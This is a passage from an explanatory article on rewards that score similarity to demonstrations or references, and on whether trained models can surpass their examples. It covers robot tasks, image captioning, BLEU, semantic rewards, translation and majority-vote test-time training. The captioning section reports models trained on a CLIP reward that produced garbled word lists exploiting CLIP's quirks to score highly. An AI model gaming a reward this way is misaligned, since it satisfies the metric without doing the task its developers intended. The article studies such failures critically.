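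They build on an existing method that trains a network f to predict how close a state is to completion. A demonstrated state with k steps remaining has the value δᵏ, where δ is a number such as 0.95, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is f(s′) − f(s). States that only the robot has visited get a value of zero, which discourages shortcuts. If the robot leaves the demonstrated path with 20 steps remaining, it loses 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. It earns about 0.81 if it rejoins the path with 4 steps remaining, but until then the detour has only reduced its total reward.

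When a stretch of the robot's own path begins and ends in states where the network has high confidence, Li and colleagues fill in the missing values by interpolating between the two ends. Halfway through the shortcut, the interpolated value is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so the robot gets credit for steady progress in places that no demonstrator visited.

The table gives the average number of steps to the goal in two simulated tasks. In the grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, while the robot could also move diagonally. In the maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration.

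| | Grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32 | 264 |
| Existing method | above 32 | 113 |
| With interpolation | 25.2 | 100–103 |
| Shortest possible | 24 | not reported |

The grid provides the clearest evidence that a policy can beat its examples. The only demonstration was the shortest path available to the demonstrator, so the trained policy did better than the best example, not just the average. It did so because it was rewarded for progress along a better route.

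In the maze, most of the improvement came without interpolation. The existing method took less than half as long as the demonstrators, probably because a robot can accelerate harder without leaving the demonstrated route. In the grid, improvement required a different route, which the existing method didn't find. Penalizing each step was no substitute for interpolation, since the existing method took between 111 and 119 steps in the maze with penalties of three different sizes.

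On a real robot arm, the new policy picked up a cube in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100. The new policy was therefore about eight times faster, which the paper rounds to ten. Both policies received the positions of the gripper and the cube as numbers, which avoids the problems with camera images that affect CLIP. The method requires a task with a clear goal state and measures improvement mainly by speed, so it wouldn't help a robot learn to kneel more gracefully than its demonstrator.

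### Comparing whole videos

A reward can also compare a video of the entire attempt with a video of a demonstration. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) records an episode of 128 steps and reduces it to 32 frames. A network trained on videos of people turns these frames into one embedding. At the end of the episode, the robot receives the dot product of this embedding and the demonstration's as its reward. All earlier rewards are zero.

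With a single demonstration, robots learned to move a kettle and open two kinds of cabinet in a simulated kitchen. They also picked up the demonstrator's habits. In one demonstration, the demonstrator opened a sliding cabinet with a wide circular arc. The robot made the same arc, missed the handle on the first try and corrected itself. In another, the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The robot copied the twirl, missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

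With a dot-product reward, a longer embedding in the same direction as the demonstration's would score higher than the demonstration itself. But the robots copied the demonstrator's style, which suggests that the embedding was sensitive to it. A reward based only on the end state would not have depended on the arc or the twirl.

The researchers also used ordinary CLIP to compare only the last image with a sentence, and found that this gave no useful signal. They suggest that a still image lacks information about movement and about whether the task is complete. So although comparing only end states leaves more room for improvement, it may not teach the task at all if the embedding doesn't distinguish success from failure.

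Comparing whole videos can give a faster performance a lower score. Suppose a demonstration opens a drawer at a steady rate over the whole video, and the reward compares frames from the same moment. A robot that opens the drawer in half the time and then waits differs from the demonstration by an average of a quarter of the drawer's full travel. A robot that moves at half the demonstrator's speed and leaves the drawer half open differs by the same average amount, so the two get the same score even though only the first opens the drawer fully.

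In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove by constructing an example that a reward that depends on matching the demonstration's timing can score a slow policy that never completes the task higher than one that does. They also trained robots on demonstrations with altered timing, such as long pauses, and RoboCLIP failed on all of their object-handling tasks. RoboCLIP embeds the video as a whole instead of matching individual frames, so that failure may have other causes.

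The way the designer uses the videos also affects what the reward favors. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes 16 evenly spaced frames from both the robot's video and the goal video. If the robot's video ends when the task does, making the same movements twice as fast produces the same 16 frames, so the comparison neither penalizes nor rewards speed. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) uses a video as a series of targets. The robot earns reward for becoming more similar to the current target frame, and a later frame becomes the target once the robot is close enough. This leaves the robot some freedom in how it gets from one target to the next.

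Huey and colleagues keep the order of the demonstration but drop its timing. They treat each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and estimate the probability C that the robot has covered the first j subgoals in order by step t:

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) · P(t, j)

P(t, j) is close to 1 when the robot's current image is close to frame j. The reward at each step is the probability that the robot has covered every earlier subgoal, multiplied by how closely its current image matches the final frame. A robot that completes the subgoals quickly collects this reward for more steps, so the reward favors finishing sooner than the demonstrator even though it uses the whole video. The reward still requires the robot to follow the demonstrated sequence, and would penalize a shortcut like the diagonal in the grid.

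With this reward, robots averaged 50% of the expert's return on the object-handling tasks, compared with 11% for the best frame-matching method. The formula sets no upper limit on speed, but most of these robots were still learning to do the task at all.

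## Rewards for closeness to reference texts

For text, a designer usually compares the output with a reference text, a model answer written by a person or a stronger language model. In image captioning, the designer can compare a caption with captions that people wrote or with the picture itself. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*.

### Captions compared with captions or with the picture

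The researchers trained a model to predict human captions of MS-COCO photos word by word, using five captions per photo, then continued its training with different rewards. One was CIDEr, which measures how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) a caption shares with the human ones, giving more weight to n-grams that are rare in the dataset. Another was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the caption and the photo. To test how specific the captions were, the researchers gave each one to CLIP and counted how often CLIP ranked the right photo first.

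| Captions | CIDEr similarity to human captions | Right photo ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | not reported | 29.5% |
| Model trained only to predict human captions | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| With CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| With CIDEr and CLIP rewards | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| With CLIP reward | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| With CLIP and grammar rewards | 71.0 | 35.8% |

The CIDEr reward made the captions more similar to what people had written, but no better at identifying the photo. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the references, which often mention only the most prominent objects. Individual people do add details, as their 29.5% score shows, but the model probably can't predict which ones, so it gets a higher reward by mentioning only what most people mention.

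The CLIP reward raised retrieval well above the human level, but it also produced garbled text. One airport caption ended with "a terminal window motion position area motionn." CLIP's training had never required it to tell fluent sentences from lists of relevant words, so Cho and colleagues trained its text network to distinguish human captions from copies with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added the resulting grammar score to the reward. The captions became readable and still retrieved the right photo more often than the human ones. One included a blue sign on a busy street that was missing from all five human captions.

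Ten annotators then compared captions for 50 photos. They preferred captions from the CLIP and grammar rewards to those from the CIDEr reward by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest tied. They also preferred them to captions from the model that had only learned to predict human captions, but by a smaller margin of 49.0% to 41.8%.

The annotators never saw the human captions, so the retrieval test is the only evidence that the model outdid people. The test and the reward both used CLIP, so a caption that exploits CLIP's quirks would do well on both. The garbled captions had the best retrieval score. The human retrieval score comes from only the first of the five captions for each photo.

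Another result suggests that the references mattered as much as the CIDEr formula. Cho and colleagues asked people to write more detailed captions for 1,000 images. The model trained with the CLIP and grammar rewards had a CIDEr score of 19.3 against these captions, while the model trained on CIDEr scored 12.8. The CIDEr-trained model had scored higher against the ordinary captions.

### Comparing an answer with the request

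When an answer has no reference text to match, a designer can compare it with the instruction that prompted it. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) have a small language model guess the instruction from the answer alone. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, measured by the F1 score (the harmonic mean of the share of guessed words that are right and the share of real words that the guess includes).

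This reward needs no reference answer, so no reference can cap it. Training OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, with this reward raised its average over five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.6. A 1.7-billion-parameter model made the guesses. When that smaller model rated each answer directly instead, the average reached 63.5.

The reward may have a different limit, because an adequate essay and an excellent one can score about the same if both make the instruction easy to predict. A wrong answer may not lose much either. In an example from the paper, someone asks which animal symbolizes the U.S. and the answer is pandas, so the model predicts that the question was about China. The two questions still share most of their words, and the wrong answer keeps roughly three-quarters of the reward.

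A test of 13 small models is consistent with this concern. Each model had to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With this method, the models averaged 59.6% when the answers differed in whether they stayed on topic, but only 27.9% when they differed in factual accuracy and 27.2% for mathematics.

### How BLEU scores a text

BLEU, originally a measure for machine translation, is one of the simplest ways to compare a text with a reference. With its usual equal weights, the formula is

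BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word beyond that doesn't help. BP, the penalty for short outputs, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the output's length and r is the reference's.

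Suppose the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The output "The capital of Australia is Sydney" matches 5 of 6 single words, 4 of 5 two-word sequences, 3 of 4 three-word sequences and 2 of 3 four-word sequences. Its score is the geometric mean of these fractions, (1/3)^(1/4), or about 0.76. "Canberra is Australia's capital" is correct but shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so it scores 0 unless the designer smooths the formula.

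Under BLEU, the reference scores 1, the maximum. If an output repeats a 100-word reference exactly and then adds 100 words of useful new detail, about half of its n-grams have no match, and its score drops to about 0.5. With several references, BLEU uses the highest count of each n-gram in any one of them. An output can then combine phrases from different references, but each reference still gets the maximum score.

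### BLEU as a training reward

BLEU works surprisingly well given these flaws. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, first tested it on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They had strong language models write references and predicted that users would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score. With five references per prompt, these predictions were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

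They also tested two learned reward models, which other researchers had trained on large sets of human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with users 76.7% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model agreed 75.6% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 77.6% according to its results section. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so BLEU comes close to the larger model whichever number is right. BLEU did best on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

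They started with 50,000 prompts that had reference answers, 45% written by people and the rest by language models. They trained on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks, as judged by another language model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random reward | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 |
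| BLEU reward | 44.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many steps as with BLEU | 45.8 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 |
| The developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 |

Fine-tuning here means training the model to predict the reference answers word by word. The BLEU reward does much better than fine-tuning after one pass, but the advantage disappears when both get the same number of training steps. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning for that many steps scored 37.7, compared with 33.8 for the BLEU reward. So the BLEU reward is a workable substitute for a learned reward model, but not clearly a better use of the references than fine-tuning on them.

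Two of the paper's coauthors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better than or tied with the reward-model-trained model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The BLEU-trained model also answered more accurately than either the fine-tuned model or the reward-model-trained one on two of three sets of factual questions, so mistakes like the one about Sydney don't seem to dominate in practice.

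### Did the trained models beat the references?

Chang and colleagues don't report a comparison between their trained models' answers and the references, so their main results don't test whether a model can outperform its references. A side experiment comes closer to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from one language model at a time. With references from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trained model averaged 41.9 on the benchmarks, while Llama itself averaged 40.1.

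The student's advantage came from two of the four benchmarks, and it scored one point lower on each of the others. If the difference is real, it is probably because Qwen2.5-7B had already learned things that the Llama model hadn't. The developer's own version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 51.2, which supports this explanation. The BLEU reward may have taught the student the form of a good answer, while the content came from its earlier training. But this is evidence about the policy, since the reward still gave its highest score to the Llama model's own text.

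A better writer doesn't necessarily provide better references for training. Of the five models that Chang and colleagues tried, chatbot users ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro highest, but training on its references gave an average of only 34.6, about the same as no training. Its answers averaged 670 tokens, so the student, which could write at most 512 during training, couldn't match them in full.

### Closeness in meaning

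An embedding reward can give credit to an answer that says the same thing in different words. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, trains a small "child" model to match a stronger "parent." If p is the embedding of the parent's answer and x that of the child's, the reward is

r(x) = max(0, cos(x, p))^α

The exponent α is at least 1 and makes the reward steeper near the parent's answer. With α = 4, a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.41, and 0.9 gives 0.66. For any α, the reward reaches its maximum of 1 when an answer's embedding points in the same direction as the parent's.

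Plashchinsky acknowledges that the child therefore can't systematically outperform the parent in the embedding space, and that it will reproduce the parent's errors. But as the evidence on numbers showed, a wrong digit can barely change an embedding, so a child that corrected the parent's arithmetic might lose almost no reward, although it wouldn't gain any either.

The experiments couldn't have revealed a ceiling. The children were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the parent was GPT-4o mini. The five tasks were simple ones, such as naming opposites, mixing colors and copying text. The similarity reward rose during training, while a reward for exactly correct answers stayed near zero because the children almost never earned it. Plashchinsky measured the rewards but not how many answers were right.

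Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, give a better idea of the value of freedom in wording. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model to write Tibetan headlines and to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. They fine-tuned one version on all the references. They briefly fine-tuned the other on some of them, then rewarded it for embedding similarity to the rest and for using only the right script. Without the script reward, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, which the bilingual embedding didn't penalize enough.

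For headlines, the version trained with the similarity reward shared fewer word sequences with the references than the fine-tuned version did, but a language model acting as judge preferred its headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%. For translation, the judge preferred the fine-tuned version by 59.2% to 33.5%. An article can have many good headlines, so staying close to the wording of one is probably less useful than in translation. The judge compared only the two trained versions, so even the preferred headlines may be worse than the references.

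### Translations that beat their references

Machine translation provides more direct evidence, because some models now translate as well as the people who write the references. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared human translations from a widely used dataset with those of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They scored all the translations with two large models that judge a translation using only its source text.

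For translations into English, one of these judges, KIWI-XXL, scored ALMA's version above the human one for 73% of sentences and GPT-4's for 79%. With the other judge, XCOMET, the figures were 60% and 54%. For translations from English, the human versions were slightly better on average, but the models still won between 35% and 49% of the comparisons. In a Chinese sentence about an appointment to Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, the human translation leaves the council's name as "CEP," while both models write it out, which a reward for overlap with the reference would penalize.

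Xu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on references "inherently caps" a model at their quality. Their alternative is to collect three translations of each sentence (the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's), and let the judges pick the best and the worst. If w is the best translation of sentence x and l the worst, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β log π(w | x) − β log π(l | x)) − log π(w | x)

π is the probability the policy assigns to a translation, σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The term with σ pushes the policy to give w a higher probability than l. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on w, which keeps the policy close to the preferred translations. The human translation is the target only if it ranks first, and if it ranks last, the policy learns to avoid it.

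The table shows KIWI-XXL scores on separate test sentences, averaged over five languages.

| Translations | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| ALMA | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| ALMA fine-tuned on the preferred translations | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| ALMA with the contrastive loss | 85.7 | 82.4 |

For translation from English, the contrastive loss moved ALMA from just below the human references to clearly above them. Fine-tuning on the same preferred translations didn't help in this direction, so better examples weren't enough without also teaching the policy what to avoid.

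But the table also counts against the strong version of the claim that imitation caps a model at the quality of its examples. ALMA had been fine-tuned on human translations, and its translations into English already scored higher than the human references before the new training. As with the language models that learned from many simulated experts, imitation may have averaged out the mistakes of individual translators.

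Xu and colleagues used the same automatic judges to choose the training data and evaluate the results, which weakens the scores as evidence. But when they used only one of the judges to choose the data, the scores from the other improved as well. They also asked four bilingual people to rate 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 for the original ALMA to 5.16 for the new version. This is good evidence that the training improved the translations, but the raters didn't score the human references, so the evidence that the model surpassed them comes only from automatic judges.

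### Learners below and above their references

Closeness to a reference can be a good reward for a weak learner and a bad one for a strong learner. The two-score case shows why. With a single reference of quality R, the reward is −(q − R)² − s², where q is an answer's quality and s is how far its style differs from the reference's. If two answers have qualities q₁ < q₂, the better one's advantage in reward is

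(q₂ − q₁)(2R − q₁ − q₂) + s₁² − s₂²

If the reference has quality R = 8 and style is held fixed, improving an answer's quality from 2 to 3 increases the reward by 11, but improving it from 7 to 8 increases the reward by only 1, and improving it from 8 to 9 reduces the reward by 1. In general, closeness correctly ranks two answers in the same style as long as their average quality is below that of the reference.

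The effect of style doesn't shrink in the same way. If the better of two answers has a less familiar style that lowers its score by 4 points, it still scores higher when the qualities are 2 and 3, but scores lower when they are 7 and 8. Closeness therefore becomes unreliable before the learner reaches the level of the references.

Results from Chang and colleagues fit this account. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 prompts where its answers overlapped least with the references raised its benchmark average from 34.3 to 45.3. Training on medium-overlap prompts raised it to 38.8, and training on high-overlap prompts lowered it slightly, to 33.4. But overlap is not the same as quality, and the model may have had less to learn from the high-overlap prompts.

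BLEU's agreement with users also depended on the quality of the references. It agreed with them more than 72% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o wrote the single reference for each Chatbot Arena prompt, but only 60.9% of the time when the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote it, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. Many of the answers that users were comparing were probably better than Qwen's reference, so the answer closer to it was often the worse of the two.

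### Judges that see a reference

A language model judging answers can read the reference without having to reward similarity to it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested how much reading a reference helps. They gave judges pairs of answers from five datasets and measured how often each judge chose the answer people preferred. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and the judges were GPT-4o itself and 11 weaker models.

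| Instruction to the judge | 11 weaker judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer, without a reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Choose the answer more similar to the reference | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| Choose the better answer, using the reference as a guide | 79.1% | 87.6% |

Even choosing purely by similarity to the reference worked better for the weaker judges than using their own judgment, but it worsened the choices of GPT-4o, which was as capable as the writer of the references. Telling the judges to use the reference as a guide worked best in both cases, although GPT-4o gained less than a point from it.

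Shi and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o's references with weaker ones. Llama-3.1-70B chose correctly 83.2% of the time without a reference and 85.6% with one from GPT-4o, but only 83.4% with one from Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller model. (An appendix gives Llama-3.1-70B's score without a reference as 80.3%, but that matches its result on one dataset alone.) Tulu-2-7B's references helped a smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, more, raising its score from 71.0% to 73.1%. Although the weak references did little for the stronger judge, they didn't mislead it, presumably because it was free to disagree with them.

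They then used such judges for training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. This model then wrote five answers to each prompt. A judge or formula ranked the answers to produce pairs of better and worse ones for further training. The table gives scores on two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
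|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then trained on word overlap with the references | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| Then trained on embedding similarity to the references | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| Then trained on its own judgments, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then trained on its own judgments, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references | 84.8 | 94.9 |

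Both similarity rewards improved the fine-tuned model, as expected for a learner still below its references. A judge with access to the references improved it more. However, no version scored close to DeepSeek-V3 on Arena-Hard, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen to a learner above that level.

One of the judge's instructions discourages content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output." This may prevent padding, but a judge that followed it strictly would also mark down useful additions, much as BLEU does. Replacing the formula with a judge removes the ceiling only if the instructions allow the judge to rate an answer above the reference.

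### The same learner can be on both sides

A learner's average score isn't enough to decide when to stop rewarding similarity. KIWI-XXL scored GPT-4's translations from English slightly lower than the human ones on average, 87.3 to 87.9, but higher for 49% of the sentences. A reward for closeness to the human translations would have pushed GPT-4 toward lower-scoring translations on about half of the sentences, even though, judging by the average, it still had something to learn.

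Xu and colleagues avoid this by comparing the reference with the model's own output for each sentence. A designer with a similarity reward could do the same and drop every reference that is worse than the model's output. This requires a judge that can tell when an answer is better than the reference, and a judge that reliable could provide the reward directly. Using similarity would then mainly save computing time. Chang and colleagues found that computing BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than running an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

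## When the average is better than its members

Choosing between a reference and the model's own output requires a judge that can tell which is better. A designer with several flawed examples may not need a judge, because the average of the examples can be better than any one of them. In that case, premise 3 of the ceiling argument, that the center is no better than the examples, is false.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

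Suppose a robot throws a ball at a target at (0, 0), and the embedding contains only the place where the ball lands. Three preferred throws land at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each misses by 1 in a different direction, and their average is the target itself. A reward for closeness to the average gives its highest score to a perfect throw, although nobody demonstrated one. (People can likewise recognize the prototype of a set of dot patterns without having seen it.)

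Suppose a steady wind carries all three throws 2 units to the right. They land at (3, 0), (1.5, 0.87) and (1.5, −0.87). Their average is (2, 0), which misses by 2, while two of the throws miss by only 1.73. Averaging removes the errors that differ between throws but keeps the error they share. The average beats all of these three throws only if the wind shifts them by less than 1 unit.

For squared distances there is an exact rule. If t is the target and m the average of the examples, then

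average of ‖eᵢ − t‖² = ‖m − t‖² + average of ‖eᵢ − m‖²

With the wind, this becomes 5 = 4 + 1. The last term measures how much the examples differ from one another, and it can't be negative. So the average always does at least as well as the examples do on average, and its advantage grows the more they differ.

The same holds for any measure of quality that is concave in the embedding, meaning that the quality at a point between two others is never below the value that a straight line between them would give. If q is concave, then

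q(m) ≥ (q(e₁) + … + q(eₙ)) / n

The right-hand side is the examples' average quality, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that m is better than the best example, and in the two-score case m wasn't.

If quality isn't concave, the average can be worse than every example. A robot arm can reach around a post on the left or right, but the average of the two paths runs into the post. A designer can avoid this by grouping similar examples and averaging each group, as Fei and colleagues did with successful robot attempts.

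Averaging helps more when examples can go wrong in many ways. Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates and each example is off by about 1 in each, independently of the other examples. Each example then misses the target by about 10. Among 100 such examples, the closest still misses by about 8, while their average misses by about 1.

Only some reward formulas benefit from averaging. A reward for closeness to the nearest example gives a perfect throw a lower score than any of the three flawed examples, so it rewards copying an example's errors.

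### Majority votes

The answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" can't be usefully averaged, but people can vote on which city is the capital of Australia. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

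Shared errors limit a vote just as the wind limits the average throw. Suppose a quarter of the questions are trick questions that every judge gets wrong, and each judge is right 80% of the time on the others. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. As more judges join, the majority's accuracy now approaches 75% instead of 100%, because adding judges doesn't help with the trick questions.

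### Chess players who outvote themselves

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess model can play better than everyone whose games it learned from. They trained separate models on games from the website Lichess by human players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model learned only to predict how the written record of a game continues, and received no ratings, rules or picture of the board.

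A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses moves from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts players would. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't outperform the best player. If f₁, …, fₖ are the players' probabilities of making each move, the imitator learns their average, (f₁ + … + fₖ) / k. The expected quality of its moves is then the average of the players' expected qualities, which can't exceed the best player's.

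A low temperature works like a vote among the players, because the model mostly plays their most common move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, and near 0 it plays it almost always. But if the other 60% all make the same blunder, the model near 0 almost always makes it too.

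Zhang and colleagues had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 were both rated around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass 1500.

They suspect that stronger players' mistakes vary less. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Moves in common positions were less varied in the data with higher rating caps. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because there were only three caps and most positions after the opening occur only once.

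The advantage came from a small number of positions. According to Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. That fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The researchers stress that they have shown only the removal of errors, and that the models didn't find ideas that human players couldn't.

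This is imitation, without a similarity reward or an embedding distance. The mechanism carries over because a similarity reward can also be highest for what the examples have in common. Training then pushes the policy toward that behavior instead of reproducing the examples' variety, much as a low temperature does. But a vote picks the most common move, which at least one player made, while a prototype can lie between the examples, where the behavior may be bad.

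### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill denoising" for removing independent errors. They trained GPT-2 on their simulated experts' texts about made-up facts. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it stayed close to the experts' accuracy. A vote can work even when most experts are wrong, because about 20 agree on the correct answer while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

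Skill selection handles errors that experts share. If most people hold the same misconception about a point of law, a vote fails, but a model can still learn the right answer if lawyers write about law more often than other people do. With two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if

average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, and g is the expert's share of the training text on that question. The condition requires that, on the whole, experts write more about the questions they are better at.

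In skill generalization, the model combines facts from different experts, none of whom knows them all. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born. A model that has learned both facts may be able to give the founder's birthplace.

A similarity reward can provide the benefits of denoising by using a prototype, and those of selection if the designer takes the examples for each task from people who are good at it. Generalization is harder to reward, because a correct combination of two experts' knowledge may not be close to anything either of them produced. The policy might still generalize, but the reward wouldn't necessarily favor doing so.

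### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A model can also supply the examples itself. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model trains on questions that come without answers. It writes 64 solutions to each question, and the method treats the most common final answer as correct. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise. This is a consensus reward, because it depends only on agreement with the model's other outputs.

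The table shows the average accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and the other benchmarks contain math problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 |

The model trained on the test questions themselves, but without their answers. Training on one mathematics benchmark also improved its results on the others.

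The untrained model's majority vote is a more relevant comparison for the ceiling, since it provided the first training targets. On every benchmark where Zuo and colleagues made this comparison, single answers from the trained 7B model were more accurate than the untrained model's vote over 64 answers. They also report that a 1.5B model's single answers on AMC ended up more than 20 points above its initial vote over 16 answers. In the main results, that model improved on AMC by 20.3 points in total, so unless the two runs differ, the initial vote was hardly more accurate than a single answer from the untrained model.

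### How a model can beat its own vote

If training only made each question's most common answer more common, the model would end up exactly as accurate as a majority vote over its initial answers. Suppose a test has ten questions with two plausible answers each. The model answers six of them correctly 60% of the time and the other four 40% of the time, so its average accuracy is 52%. Rewarding the majority answer pushes accuracy toward 100% on the six questions and toward 0% on the four, so the average rises to 60%, the accuracy of the initial vote.

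To go further, the model has to change some of its majority answers. This can happen because the vote is repeated throughout training, and what the model learns from one question can help with another. The reward also penalizes many wrong answers even when the vote is wrong. If the correct answer is 12 and the majority answer is 15, a solution that ends in 9 still correctly gets a reward of 0.

At the start of training on AIME, the 7B model's votes were right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers, so most wrong solutions disagreed with the vote and correctly earned no reward. The 92% figure overstates how good the reward is, because whenever the vote is wrong, every solution that earns a reward of 1 is also wrong.

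Some of the improvement may come from the smaller model learning to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit, rather than getting better at mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, its solutions shrank from an average of about 2,340 tokens to 620.

### Popular wrong answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways in which a vote can be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that a vote over m samples picks the less likely answer by chance. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

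U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

If the model gives the right answer with probability ρ, then V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). With m = 201 samples and ρ = 0.6, the vote is wrong at most 1.8% of the time. With ρ = 0.4, it is wrong at least 98.2% of the time, and taking more samples makes it wrong more often. Wang and colleagues point out that you generally can't tell from the model's own answers which case applies. Their method therefore addresses only the sampling noise, by making smaller changes to the model when the vote is close.

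In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who include several developers of test-time reinforcement learning, analyze rewards that a model derives from its confidence or the agreement among its own answers. They conclude that all such rewards amplify the model's initial preferences, which helps when the answers it is confident in tend to be correct. In their experiments, accuracy first rose and later fell with every such method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on the details of the method. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

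In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three small models did on individual problems during training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They got worse on 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch.

These figures don't mean that training did more harm than good, because the 0.7% leaves out problems that a model had solved sometimes and now solved almost always. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, but its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. As in the ten-question case, gains on some questions hid losses on others in the average. The losses also depended heavily on the model. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems.

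### Early lock-in

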